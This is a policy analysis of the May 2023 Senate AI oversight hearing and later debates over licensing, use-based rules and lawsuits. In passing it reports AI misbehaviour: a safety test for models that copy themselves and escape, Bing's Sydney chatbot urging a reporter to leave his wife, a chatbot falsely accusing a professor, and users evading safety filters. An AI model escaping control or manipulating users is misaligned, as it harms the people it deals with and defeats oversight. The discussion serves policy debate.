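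Other people raised the idea of an agency at the hearing, but Altman had written in his 2015 posts that regulating superhuman machine intelligence would require a new one. He thought this was necessary because the government had lost the tech community's trust. His plan then did not include licenses and was closer to a registration law with some safety rules.

### Where the subject came back

Extinction came up again about halfway through the hearing, when Kennedy offered the hypothesis that people could use AI "to kill all of us". This time Altman talked about safety tests instead of jobs. His example was a test for a model that can copy itself and escape, much like the program from 2015 that tries to survive and reproduce. This is a different danger from Kennedy's, in which people do the killing. Altman did not explain the connection, and Kennedy went on to ask who could run the agency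 and how much Altman earned.

Marcus raised the subject twice more. When Booker said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, Marcus answered that there were more genies to come, such as machines that could improve themselves. In the second round, he said "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", apart from a brief allusion by Altman. He did not think AI had reached that point yet, but he wanted people to plan for machines that do more in the world than hold conversations. Blumenthal replied that in a sense they had been talking about bad actors who manipulate AI, and the discussion turned to fraud and "counterfeit people".

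Altman soon agreed that it was appropriate to focus on current risks, but added that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away. Marcus, who was sitting next to him, then said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was apparent in person in a way that television did not convey.

Hawley spoke next and read out a list he had been keeping of potential harms: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior, manipulation of opinion and damage to free elections. "Did I miss anything?" he asked, and went on to the six-month pause without waiting for an answer.

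The table gives the main subjects that each senator raised, with the nearest that he or she came to catastrophe.

| Senator | Main subjects | Nearest approach to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (D), chair | Voice cloning, product labels, jobs, privacy, enforcement | Quoted the 2015 warning |
| Hawley (R) | Manipulation of voters, targeted attention, the pause, lawsuits | Compared AI with the atom bomb |
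| Durbin (D) | Liability, Congress's ability to keep up, international rules | Repeated "quite wrong" |
| Blackburn (R) | Privacy, musicians' rights | None |
| Klobuchar (D) | Election misinformation, local news | None |
| Graham (R) | Liability, a licensing agency, China, weapons | Drones that select their own targets |
| Coons (D) | Safety before release, elections, democratic values | Concern about proliferation |
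| Kennedy (R) | Specific reforms, who would run an agency | AI used to kill everyone |
| Hirono (D) | Harmful content, faked images, the design of a licensing scheme | "Major harms" from AGI |
| Padilla (D) | Languages other than English, bias, diversity | None |
| Ossoff (D) | Legal definitions, predictive policing, privacy, children | None of his own, though Altman's answer to him mentioned biological agents |
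| Booker (D) | Corporate concentration, OpenAI's structure, the pause | None |
| Welch (D) | The need for an agency and its perils, disinformation | Compared AI systems with nuclear reactors |

Only Blumenthal and Kennedy talked about AI ending all human life, and Blumenthal was quoting someone else. But jobs did not dominate the hearing either. Hawley put them on his list and Welch referred to economic transformation, while at least six senators talked about elections or disinformation. The warning about extinction was taken as a warning about jobs in only one exchange, and this seems to reflect Blumenthal's worries rather than the subcommittee's.

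### What Altman put in writing

Altman's written testimony does not mention extinction. In a section on "Economic Impacts", he expected a near-term mix of higher productivity and new, changed and lost jobs. OpenAI had published a preliminary analysis of the effect of language models on the labor market, and was funding research on policies such as modernized unemployment insurance. So Altman had a prepared position on jobs when Blumenthal asked about them.

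He wrote much less about catastrophe in his written testimony. Besides mentioning the outside test of GPT-4, he wrote that OpenAI was developing ways to assess models for capabilities that might be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security". That could cover a model that helps someone make a weapon, or a model that escapes. He did not mention that he had once thought humanity might not survive.

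Two weeks after the hearing, Altman and other AI executives and researchers signed a much plainer warning, a 22-word statement published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Like Altman's phrase "quite wrong" at the hearing, the statement doesn't explain how this might happen. But it explicitly mentions extinction, so readers could not mistake it for a warning about jobs.

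OpenAI's post on superintelligence, published in between, also discussed existential risk, so Altman had publicly named the danger twice within two weeks. This makes it hard to argue that he was hiding his views from the public, although he had not shared them with the senators when they asked.

### How the news reports told it

A handful of reports illustrate how the exchange reached the public, though they are far too few to count as a survey. Zahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO warns Senate*, led with the "quite wrong" line for ABC News, and CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* put it in the headline. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023) mentioned Altman's worst fear by the third paragraph.

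Altman had not said what would go wrong, so reporters had to describe the danger themselves. Zahn wrote that AI could do significant harm if it fell into "a downward spiral". CBS News reported Altman as saying that AI could do significant harm unless it was properly regulated, a condition he had not attached to his answer. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI* (2023) described his fear as "major harmful disruption for people", which could easily mean mass unemployment. The Philadelphia Inquirer was more careful, and reported that Altman had "mostly avoided specifics" when pressed on his worst fear.

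Fox News also quoted Altman as worrying about harm from "the technology industry", whereas the official record has "the technology, the industry". In the official version the technology itself could do the harm, which is closer to the 2015 posts. A comma in a transcript of someone thinking aloud is weak evidence of what he meant, but it shows how small a difference in wording separated the two meanings.

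News reports covered the jobs half of the conversation well. CNN (2023) printed most of the end of Altman's first answer, including his optimism about the jobs of the future, and The Philadelphia Inquirer contrasted his outlook with Blumenthal's concern about the job market. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* (2023) also mentioned that concern, but left out the 2015 quotation, Blumenthal's interpretation of it and Marcus's intervention. DW did report that Altman wanted safeguards against models that could copy themselves and escape, but not the fear behind this precaution.

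Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* credited Marcus, citing the journalist Issie Lapowsky's observation that a fellow witness, not a senator, had pressed Altman to answer.

*Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) does not belong in the comparison because O'Brien wrote it for the Associated Press before the questioning began. It describes Montgomery and Marcus as still waiting to testify.

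### Misreading, evasion or a fair answer

On the text alone, Blumenthal was wrong about what Altman had meant. But he may not have been trying to interpret the sentence. He had seven minutes and wanted to move from product labels to jobs, and the striking quotation let him do that. He said only that Altman "may" have been thinking of jobs, then asked an open question that Altman could have used to correct him. He didn't dismiss the larger danger either, and said near the end that the risk from more capable AI might be closer than a lot of people appreciate. Still, viewers could have come away thinking that "the continued existence of humanity" was a figure of speech about the labor market.

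Altman may have avoided the subject. Blumenthal had asked him for his biggest nightmare, which he had already published under his own name, and he could have corrected the misunderstanding about jobs in one sentence. He was willing to contradict senators, since he told Klobuchar that her comparison with social media was wrong and later told Hawley that the framing of the pause letter was wrong. He gave a second answer only after Marcus prompted him, and even then he gave no example. He also had a commercial reason to be careful, because his company sold GPT-4 and few executives would want to tell Congress that a later version of their product might kill everyone.

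This case is fairly good for the first answer but weaker for the hearing as a whole. Altman accepted Kennedy's premise about mass death, told Hirono that licenses were for the approach to AGI, and, unprompted, asked the senators to make time for the risks of more capable systems. A witness determined to keep the subject out of the hearing would have done none of this. But Altman consistently avoided describing the worst outcome.

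One can also defend Altman's answer about jobs as sensible. Senators were reading about GPT-4 and their constituents were using it, and it was not a superhuman machine. In the second of his 2015 posts, Altman had said that the difference between people and superhuman machine intelligence would effectively be like that between humans and aliens. In 2023 he told the senators that GPT-4 was a tool and that people had a great deal of control over how they used it. He could hold both beliefs without contradiction. He may even have called GPT-4 a tool to head off a panic about the wrong system.

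The trouble with this defense is that Blumenthal had quoted a sentence about superhuman machines, not GPT-4, and asked Altman to describe a nightmare. Altman may have meant that the current model was safe enough and a future one might not be, but he told Blumenthal only the first part. He said something like the second later, during Hirono's turn.

Another argument is that Altman was right to leave extinction out, whatever his reasons. Congress has limited time and attention, and discussing machines that do not exist would leave less of both for people AI was already harming. Marcus told the senators that a chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, and that a language model seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide. Montgomery warned of "not holding companies accountable for the harms that they're causing today", whether or not Congress created an agency.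 Companies are also more comfortable discussing future dangers, because rules about them, like Altman's licenses, need not affect anything they sell now.

This objection has force, but it doesn't fit the exchange well. The discussion moved from extinction to the future of employment, which was also mostly a forecast, so present harms got no more attention as a result. Marcus shows that one person can take both kinds of risk seriously. He gave the senators more examples of existing harm than any other witness, and he was also the one who complained that they had neglected the long term. When Kennedy asked for reforms, Marcus wanted funding for both short-term and long-term safety research.

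Altman had argued in 2015 that governments should fund research on safeguards long before anyone needed them, because nobody knew how to build them. If he was right, a Congress that deals only with current harms may start on future ones too late. A fair division of the morning would probably have given most of the time to existing products and at least ten minutes to asking Altman what he meant by his warning and why it led him to want licenses.

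Most likely, Blumenthal wanted to talk about jobs, and Altman, asked two questions, answered the easier one, which was also the last one he heard. But nobody can establish a motive from a transcript. It does not record tone of voice or hesitation, and the only evidence of that kind in it is Marcus's remark about Altman's sincerity. It also does not show whether Blumenthal had read the whole post or only a sentence an aide had picked out, or whether anyone had advised Altman to avoid the word "extinction". The two men had also talked in private, so each may have thought the other already knew what he meant.

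### Later accounts

Three weeks after the hearing, The Japan Times (2023) published a column that set Blumenthal's nightmare about jobs beside Altman's fear of significant harm to the world, which the columnist found "more vague and frightening". The column added that Altman had long believed super-intelligent machines threaten the existence of humanity, though he had not said so at the hearing. Salvo's *Sam Altman’s Greatest Fear* also identified the fear as extinction, which would result from a failure to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to share human values. Altman had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that solving it would depend on techniques nobody had discovered yet.

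Blumenthal's emphasis had shifted by the summer. On 25 July his subcommittee held another hearing, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation*. He opened by saying that the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary". The witnesses, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, discussed extinction and related dangers for much of the session. Amodei had a connection to the earlier exchange, since Altman had particularly thanked him in 2015 for reading drafts of the two posts.

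The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the change did not last. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, and in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz complained that neither Altman nor the senators would acknowledge any worry beyond "the effect on jobs". Mowshowitz himself put that phrase in quotation marks, and it is Blumenthal's exact wording from 2023, though Mowshowitz may not have been quoting him deliberately.

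Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont later took the companies' warnings more literally. In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, he cited OpenAI's 2025 promise to halt development if its models reached a "critical" level of capability before strong safeguards were in place. He told them that point had come and asked them to stand by their words.

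## The case for a licensing agency

The senators who argued for a licensing agency in May 2023 talked mostly about reactors, railroads and cars, and Marcus talked about drugs. They argued largely that, with some products, a lawsuit or fine comes too late to help the victims, so someone outside the company should examine the product before it causes harm. People can accept this argument without believing that AI could end humanity.

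### Reactors, railroads and cars

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the May hearing, Graham named statutes, lawsuits and agencies as the three time-tested ways to protect consumers from a product. AI had no statutes of its own, and he did not want an agency to replace the courts. He pointed out that the buyer of a faulty ladder can sue the manufacturer, but that there are also standards for making ladders.

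His comparison with nuclear plants was partly hopeful. He said the atom bomb had put a cloud over humanity, but nuclear power might help with climate change. On this view, licensing lets a country have power plants while restricting who can build them.

Welch supported an agency because he had concluded, after serving in both chambers, that Congress could not possibly keep up with the speed of technology. An agency can rewrite its rules without waiting for a new law. He cited as precedents the commission Congress created when railroads were harming farmers and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which it created when Wall Street lacked basic rules. He and Senator Michael Bennet already had a bill to create a digital commission, which they planned to reintroduce that year.

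Welch's commission would have been much broader than the agency Altman described. He wanted it to cover social media as well as AI, protect privacy and intellectual property, and deal with bias and disinformation. But his precedents support having an agency more than licensing products. The SEC makes companies disclose their finances before they sell shares to the public, but it does not decide whether the shares are a good buy, so its review of a share offering is closer to registration than to licensing.

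Booker compared AI to the automobile, which ended New York City's horse manure crisis but went on to cause emissions problems and tens of thousands of road deaths. He named three federal agencies that regulate motor vehicles to show that even a technology people very much want can need several regulators. Montgomery had told Graham that she didn't think AI needed its own agency, but when Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble one that did monitoring, she said, "Oh, absolutely." When he pressed her to confirm it, she talked instead about Congress having the skills and resources to regulate uses of the technology.

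Car regulation is only partly a precedent for licensing. The Environmental Protection Agency must certify a new model's emissions before anyone can sell it. For crash safety, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the government tests some of them afterwards and can order a recall. This is tolerable for cars because a defect usually shows up one crash at a time, and the manufacturer can still repair the other cars. Whether it would be tolerable for AI depends on how gradually the harm would arrive and whether anyone could undo it.

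### Marcus's version

Marcus modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new drugs before companies can sell them. He told Kennedy that somebody should have "their eyeballs on" a product before a company introduces it to 100 million people. He explained to Hirono that, to get a license, a developer would have to make a safety case showing why the benefits outweigh the harms, and scientifically qualified outsiders would judge whether the developer had dealt with enough of the dangers. He added that he was no expert on agencies and that the right design probably combined elements of several.

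The auditors Altman proposed would have checked whether a model met stated thresholds. The reviewers Marcus proposed would have had more discretion, and could have rejected a model that passed every listed test if they thought of a danger the tests missed. This discretion is safer if the list of tests is bad, as any list written in 2023 probably would have been. But it also makes decisions harder for a company to predict, and gives reviewers a lot of power over the company.

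Altman wanted licenses for models above some level of capability, whereas Marcus's trigger was how many people a product reached. Under his rule, a company could deploy to a million people, or 10 million, without outside review, and might discover the risks at that scale. Counting users is far easier than measuring capability, and the rule would have applied to products already on the market. Companies would have had to plan ahead, though, since ChatGPT reached roughly 100 million users about two months after its release.

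Marcus's trigger, the number of users, would miss a model that can do terrible harm with very few of them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of a hearing before the same subcommittee on 12 September, Microsoft president Brad Smith asked the senators to imagine an academic who builds an open-source model that does only four things well and needs relatively little data and computing power. He said this model would need controls too if somebody could use it to create the next pandemic virus. Altman's capability threshold could catch it. But a chatbot giving bad psychiatric advice to 100 million people, which also worried Marcus, might never reach that threshold, so a bill could have used both triggers.

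Marcus's second request to Kennedy was for a monitoring agency that could recall products after release. He had in mind Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and in February 2023 had urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Marcus told Booker that in Microsoft's place he would have temporarily withdrawn it. Microsoft did not, and he called this the wake-up call that led him to turn from writing mainly about technical questions to policy.

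Smith defended Microsoft in September, saying that only 20,000 people had access to the chatbot when the reporter spent two hours trying to break it, and that the company fixed the problem the next day. If that is right, Sydney's release was far too small to need review under Marcus's rule, and only the power of recall would have applied. The episode also supports his idea that companies can find faults in a small release. Hawley still objected to children as young as 13 being Microsoft's "guinea pig". Smith answered that he was not asking for trust, and that this was why there should be a licensing obligation.

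### Why before release

These comparisons show that the United States licenses some dangerous things, but not that AI is dangerous in a way that calls for a license. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes an argument about the technology itself, focusing on highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Its abstract names three features that make such models hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, it is difficult to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and it is difficult to stop its capabilities from spreading.

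A language model can have unexpected abilities because its developers do not program them one by one and learn what the model can do only after training. If a customer is the first to discover that a model can help with a weapon, the company is already selling that ability. Testing before release gives the developer and the agency a chance to find it first. Testers can still miss an ability that nobody expected, and their tests may not cover what outsiders later build on top of the model, such as Auto-GPT. Unpredictability is therefore as good a reason to monitor a model after release as to test it beforehand, and Marcus told Welch that the country needed both.

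Misuse is a problem because companies mostly make a model safer by getting it to refuse requests and putting filters around it. Smith described two such layers in Bing's chatbot, one that detects dangerous questions, such as how to blow up a school, and one that stops the chatbot from answering them. A person with bad intentions needs to find only one way of asking that the company has not blocked. An agency could require the company to remove or withhold the underlying ability before the model is released and everyone has to rely on the filters.

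Models are also easy to copy. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the September hearing that the parameters of even very large models would fit on a large USB drive. A car company can recall a car because the owner still has it and probably wants it repaired, but an AI company cannot recall published weights. This is the best of the three arguments for acting before release, at least for models whose weights a company plans to publish, because there may be no remedy afterwards. Thieves could also copy the weights of a model that the company never releases, which is an argument for security rules during development.

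The case for approval in advance is strongest when the harm would be severe and irreversible. It does not justify a license for every chatbot. Microsoft could repair Sydney overnight because it ran the model on its own computers and nobody had suffered irreversible harm.

Even then, the rules need not take the form of a license. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which cites Anderljung and colleagues for an overview of possible requirements, mentions duties to assess risks and to adopt safety and security measures. Congress could simply impose those duties and punish companies that neglected them. But a company under an ordinary duty can release its model unless officials learn of a problem and act in time, whereas a company that needs a license must first persuade them to approve the release. If the agency were slow or badly informed, ordinary duties would therefore let dangerous models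 out, while licensing would hold up safe ones. Advocates of licensing think that, for the most capable models, delaying a safe one does less harm than releasing a dangerous one.

*Frontier AI Regulation* has authors who worked for companies that such rules would cover. Among the six lead authors, Joslyn Barnhart worked at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe at OpenAI. The other 18 included people from Microsoft and from Cohere For AI, the research arm of the startup Cohere. Most of the remaining institutions were universities, think tanks and nonprofits, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Markus Anderljung was head of policy. OpenAI published the paper on its website on 6 July, seven weeks after Altman's testimony. Readers have reason to be wary of how these authors would draw the line between regulated and unregulated models, although the authors' employers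 have no bearing on whether people can copy a model's files.

Despite the companies' involvement, the paper covered existing models as well as future ones. GovAI's page for a webinar on the paper, *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?*, says the models discussed include GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude and whatever came next. Altman had told Hirono that licenses were not for what such models could do at the time.

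### Microsoft's license to deploy

Smith was the most senior Microsoft executive to back licensing before the subcommittee, and he addressed some points that Altman had left vague. He endorsed the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had just published and called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios", though not sufficient. He wanted licenses for the most advanced models and also for some high-risk uses, which Altman had not discussed.

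Ossoff asked Smith whether a company would need the license to train a model, to sell access to it, or to use it in a product. Smith said it should mostly be a license to deploy, like the certificate that Boeing needs from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before United Airlines can fly a new type of plane. He said the developer might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended, so that officials could follow the model's progress. In effect he proposed registration during training and a license at release. This was clearer than anything Altman had said on the subject, but it would still not cover internal use before release.

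He also wanted rules for the data centers that run the models, including cybersecurity requirements, and "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid. He compared the brakes to the circuit breakers in a house. To keep approval from slowing everything down, he suggested combining industry standards with national regulation and international coordination, as civil aviation had done since the 1940s.

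Smith did not know who should need a license, and told Ossoff that people in industry, government and universities were still working that out. If licenses were too hard to get, only a few big companies would have them, and he did not want to require them of people whose work was harmless.

### What a regulator could have measured

Advocates of licensing relied on the credibility of regulators who know a good deal about what they regulate. Nuclear inspectors can measure radiation, temperature and pressure. Engineers understand the main ways a reactor can fail, and can estimate the likelihood of an accident from the failure rates of its pumps and valves. A reactor also stays where it was built. An AI regulator in 2023 could have counted how many questions about pathogens a model answered correctly, but nobody knew which score separated a safe model from a dangerous one.

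Dally objected to the nuclear comparison for another reason. Blumenthal had pointed out that the United States limits nuclear proliferation partly by controlling exports of certain "chokepoint" technologies. Dally replied that AI has no real chokepoint, since companies in Asia and Europe also made chips that could run it, and customers who could not buy from Nvidia would buy from them. He had an obvious interest in selling chips. At the same hearing, Smith named Nvidia's chips as a field in which the United States led the world, but that lead did not rule out other suppliers. Dally concluded that governments could effectively regulate the use and deployment of models but would find it hard to regulate their creation. That conclusion is compatible with the license Smith wanted.

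Drugs are a closer match in one respect. The FDA can approve a drug even when researchers do not fully understand why it works, because a trial can compare patients who took it with patients who did not. Marcus wanted a similar evaluation for AI. But a drug trial tests a treatment for a particular disease and measures a result that researchers choose in advance, such as survival after five years. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and a trial of its medical advice would reveal little about its skill at computer crime.

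Marcus raised another difficulty when discussing nutrition labels. If a model was trained on a test's questions, or similar ones, a good score may only mean that it memorized the answers, a problem that drug trials do not have. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing what was in the training data, which OpenAI had not disclosed for GPT-4. Marcus therefore thought that any enforcement body must be able to inspect a system's data as well as test the system.

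The lack of good measurements is a serious problem for a licensing agency, but not a decisive one, because regulators have often started without them. In 1938 Congress began requiring drug makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, but it did not require controlled studies of whether drugs worked until 1962. Under the 1938 law, a company could generally go ahead if the government did not object within a set period. An AI agency could have begun in the same modest way, by collecting test results and blocking only the models that looked plainly dangerous, and it would have learned what to measure as it went along. Its early decisions would have been partly guesswork, and companies would have had fair grounds to complain about them.

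Aircraft certification can fail even when the engineering is well understood. Blumenthal mentioned the Boeing 737 MAX as a plane whose redesign airlines around the world waited for the United States to approve. The example is awkward because the FAA had certified the original design, leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees, before two crashes killed 346 people.

### Money and scientists

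Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in enforcement, including 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, recognized that an agency could have the power to grant licenses without knowing when to grant them. In May he warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientists, and he thought that even ten new agencies would fail without both. He said that for every success in government regulation one could think of five failures, citing the FDA, the IAEA and the SEC, three of the institutions that other speakers had held up as models.

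Existing agencies had the same problem. Coons said they were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery, who wanted to rely on them, agreed. So a shortage of experts is not in itself a reason to prefer existing agencies to a new one. Smith thought the government would need expertise in both new and existing agencies. In his view, the FDA, for example, should go on approving drugs and would have to learn to assess the AI that companies use to develop them.

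The most convincing answer to Blumenthal is to keep the licensing agency's job small. Smith said a model like GPT-4 was relatively easy to regulate because there might be only one, two or ten of them, and Altman had told Booker that a small number of leading companies would be easier to watch. An agency with ten applicants could manage with a fairly small staff of very good scientists, while one with Welch's list of responsibilities would need far more people. Licensing also shifts much of the work to the applicant, which has to produce the evidence, though the agency's scientists would still have to be good enough to notice what the applicant left out.

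It is less clear where those scientists would come from. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run the agency, Altman said he would be happy to send recommendations. Marcus wanted to bring in scientists independent of the companies, which would help with individual reviews but would not give the agency a permanent staff. He also warned that some of the monitoring tools did not exist yet. He said nobody could reliably detect and label misinformation, and probably nobody could detect a broad rise in cybercrime either. The monitoring agency he proposed would therefore have had to pay for research before it could do its whole job.

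Funding the agency may be the easier part. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and the FDA charges drug makers for reviewing their applications. The leading AI companies could have afforded similar fees, though neither hearing discussed them.

In September Blumenthal said an oversight body would also need "the will to act", which neither fees nor scientists could provide. He complained that the Federal Election Commission had often been much less than fully effective in enforcing campaign rules. That commission has six seats, no party may hold more than three of them, and opening an investigation takes four votes. An AI agency with a similar design could deadlock however many experts Congress gave it.

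## The case for regulating uses and relying on the courts

Montgomery wanted existing regulators to write rules for particular uses of AI, and Hawley wanted injured people to be able to sue AI companies. Neither plan depended on Congress building a good new agency, and both work best for the kinds of harm people were already suffering in 2023.

### IBM's precision regulation

Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, compared AI to a wrench. People can use the same wrench to assemble a desk or an airplane, but the rules for each product depend on its purpose. IBM called its version of use-based regulation "precision regulation."

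Under this approach, a chatbot that recommends restaurants would face light rules, while a system that helps decide who gets a loan or a job would face strict ones. The government would list the high-risk uses in advance, based partly on the severity and likelihood of harm, so developers would know which rules applied. Companies would have to tell people when they were interacting with an AI system. For high-risk uses, companies would also have to test their systems for bias and other effects on the public, and attest that they had done so.

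Regulating uses has an advantage over Altman's proposal because it starts from harms that people can already describe and often measure. A regulator can check whether a lending system rejects more Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. This approach also covers a small, cheap model that screens job applicants badly but would never come near a capability threshold. *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, from Brookings, similarly criticizes Altman's plan, calling licensing especially insufficient if it applies only above a certain scale of capabilities.

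But IBM also wanted a rule about the technology itself, not just its uses. Montgomery called for developers to disclose technical information about a model and the data they had trained it on.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, Graham barely let IBM's Christina Montgomery explain this position. When he asked whether she agreed that there should be an agency, she said she "would have some nuances" and wanted to build on what existed. He pressed her until she said no, then asked whether companies should need a license to produce AI tools. She answered, "some of them, potentially, yes." Graham said he couldn't understand how anyone could think that perhaps the most transformative technology ever did not need an agency.

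Montgomery told Coons that she did not want to delay rules for current risks, and that existing regulators had said they could act in their own fields.

Montgomery later conceded to Booker that she could imagine a monitoring agency as well, but about a week after that she argued against a new agency in an op-ed for The Hill, *Why a single AI regulator just won’t work*. She wrote that it would take years to create, would face the same tight budgets as existing agencies, and would lack the Federal Railroad Administration's knowledge of railroads. She wanted Congress to make "every agency an AI agency", with help from a central body of experts that would advise the regulators but have no power to regulate.

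### Google's version

Google separately took much the same position. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on how to hold AI systems accountable. Google's reply, quoted in Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*, supported "a hub-and-spoke approach", in which a central agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would inform each industry's regulators, "rather than a 'Department of AI.'" Google thought that regulators with experience in finance or health care would do better than a new agency writing general rules that fit neither.

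Those who preferred existing agencies disagreed about which one should be in charge. The Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* reported that Consumer Reports had told the NTIA that the Federal Trade Commission was best suited, and noted that NIST lacked enforcement power.

Some academic work supported this case. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that an AI "super-regulator" could have powers that duplicated or conflicted with those of other agencies. It favored mandatory reporting of harms caused by AI, along with outside audits under government oversight, because these would inform officials about the risks without requiring a much larger government. But it also warned that regulators would not apply principles such as fairness uniformly without clear guidance, which is a problem for proposals that rely on dozens of agencies to apply them. Ho (2024)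 examines the feasibility of licensing and also of the milder measures, disclosure and auditing.

Montgomery's point about budgets also weakens the case for relying on existing agencies. If one new agency would struggle to hire AI scientists, dozens of old ones would struggle more, and the advisory body she proposed would only partly solve this. The bigger problem is that some dangers belong to no particular industry. The highway safety agency can regulate a self-driving car, but it has no reason to examine a general-purpose model that might help someone make a pathogen. IBM later asked for "mechanisms for identifying gaps" in the regulatory system, so it had seen the problem, but those mechanisms would not by themselves fill the gaps they found.

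Montgomery told Coons that the European Union's draft AI Act was "very consistent" with precision regulation. Before the EU adopted the Act in 2024, however, legislators added duties for the makers of general-purpose models that apply regardless of how customers use the models.

### Whether a license could be enforced

Another argument for leaving the technology alone is that licensing it would not work. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, pointed out that malicious developers could train models without a license. To catch them, governments would have to make data centers report customers who used a lot of computing power. But the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling, so officials would have to watch ever smaller customers, in more and more countries.

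They noted that training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the most capable open-source language models in June 2023, had taken 384 Nvidia chips and 60 days to train, which they thought someone could do for under $1 million. At the cloud prices they give, training would cost between about $800,000 and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a price near the low end. They granted that a license for only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would gain "a few years of time" at most.

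A few years could help a lot if people used them to prepare. Falcon was also much weaker than GPT-4, which Altman had said cost more than $100 million to train. Cheap training makes it hard to control the capabilities of last year's best models, but the next frontier model will still be expensive, and Altman wanted licenses for models of that kind. The argument from cheap training is strongest against trying to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation permanently.

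Kapoor and Narayanan also objected that licensing would leave only a handful of companies building the best models. If thousands of apps ran on one model, a single security flaw could expose them all, and a job applicant whom the model rated poorly might be rejected by every employer. This objection is somewhat at odds with their first argument, because a license that anyone can evade should not reduce competition much. Both arguments can be true if startups and universities obey the law while criminals ignore it, but then the license would still stop many people.

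They wanted a diverse group of academics, companies and nonprofits to build and evaluate advanced models, and did not propose relying on the courts. Later that month, Narayanan and Kapoor called on AI companies to publish transparency reports. The enforcement problem they raised also applies to lawsuits, since nobody can sue a developer they cannot find. It is less of a problem for rules about uses, because the police can arrest a fraudster without knowing which model he used.

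### Hawley's right to sue

Hawley doubted that an agency would stay independent of the companies it oversaw. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked the witnesses, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He wanted a federal private right of action, which is a provision in a statute that lets individuals sue over a harm. Many federal laws do not include one. For example, customers deceived by a company cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, because only the government can enforce it.

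Hawley would have defined the right to sue broadly, to cover anyone harmed by false medical or election information from AI, and allowed class actions, in which many people with similar claims sue together. He called this crowdsourcing. The idea has merit because victims often learn about a harm before officials do, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents. A court also does not need to predict which model will be dangerous, because it can rule after harm has occurred.

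Altman was puzzled and asked, "Can't people sue us?" He was largely right, since state law already lets people sue over negligence and defective products. Montgomery added that a lender who discriminates is responsible whether a person or an AI tool made the decision. A federal right to sue would mainly have made the law clearer and more uniform. Altman said clearer laws would definitely be good.

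Durbin and Graham blamed the failures of social media on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a Facebook user falsely calls his neighbor a thief, the neighbor can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The protection does not extend to content that the service itself helped to create.

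This is why the witnesses doubted that it covered chatbots. When ChatGPT writes a false accusation, no user wrote it, so OpenAI looks more like the author than the host. Altman told Graham that his company was not claiming the protection. Justice Neil Gorsuch had raised a similar doubt that February, when the Supreme Court heard a case about YouTube's recommendations. The Court decided that case two days after the Senate hearing without ruling on Section 230. Harder cases include a chatbot that summarizes a defamatory web page. Marcus warned the senators that nobody really knew whether the law applied.

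Hawley thought Congress could fix that easily. Later in 2023 he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity, as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* notes. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in December, but Ted Cruz objected.

Marcus's main reply to Hawley was that lawsuits would make a lot of lawyers wealthy but could take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether he really thought the courts were slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways he did. Marcus also thought existing law, which deals with individual falsehoods, was not ready for someone who produces billions of them. Hawley answered that the threat of litigation is a powerful tool, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. If Hawley was right, the slowness matters less, because a company that expects to lose in ten years has a reason to be careful now. Marcus thought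 lawsuits were not enough on their own, though he was not asking to take them away.

IBM's position on private lawsuits changed. When Blumenthal suggested that the duty of care Montgomery favored would fit a private right of action, she said, "Yes, that's exactly right." But on 5 June, in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) asked for enforcement by expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action" and for federal law to override state laws on similar concerns. She saw no need for a new liability framework because judges could mostly work through the questions using existing common law, though she agreed that Section 230 should not protect AI. Under this plan, an injured person could still have brought an ordinary negligence claim, but not the new kind of claim Hawley wanted.

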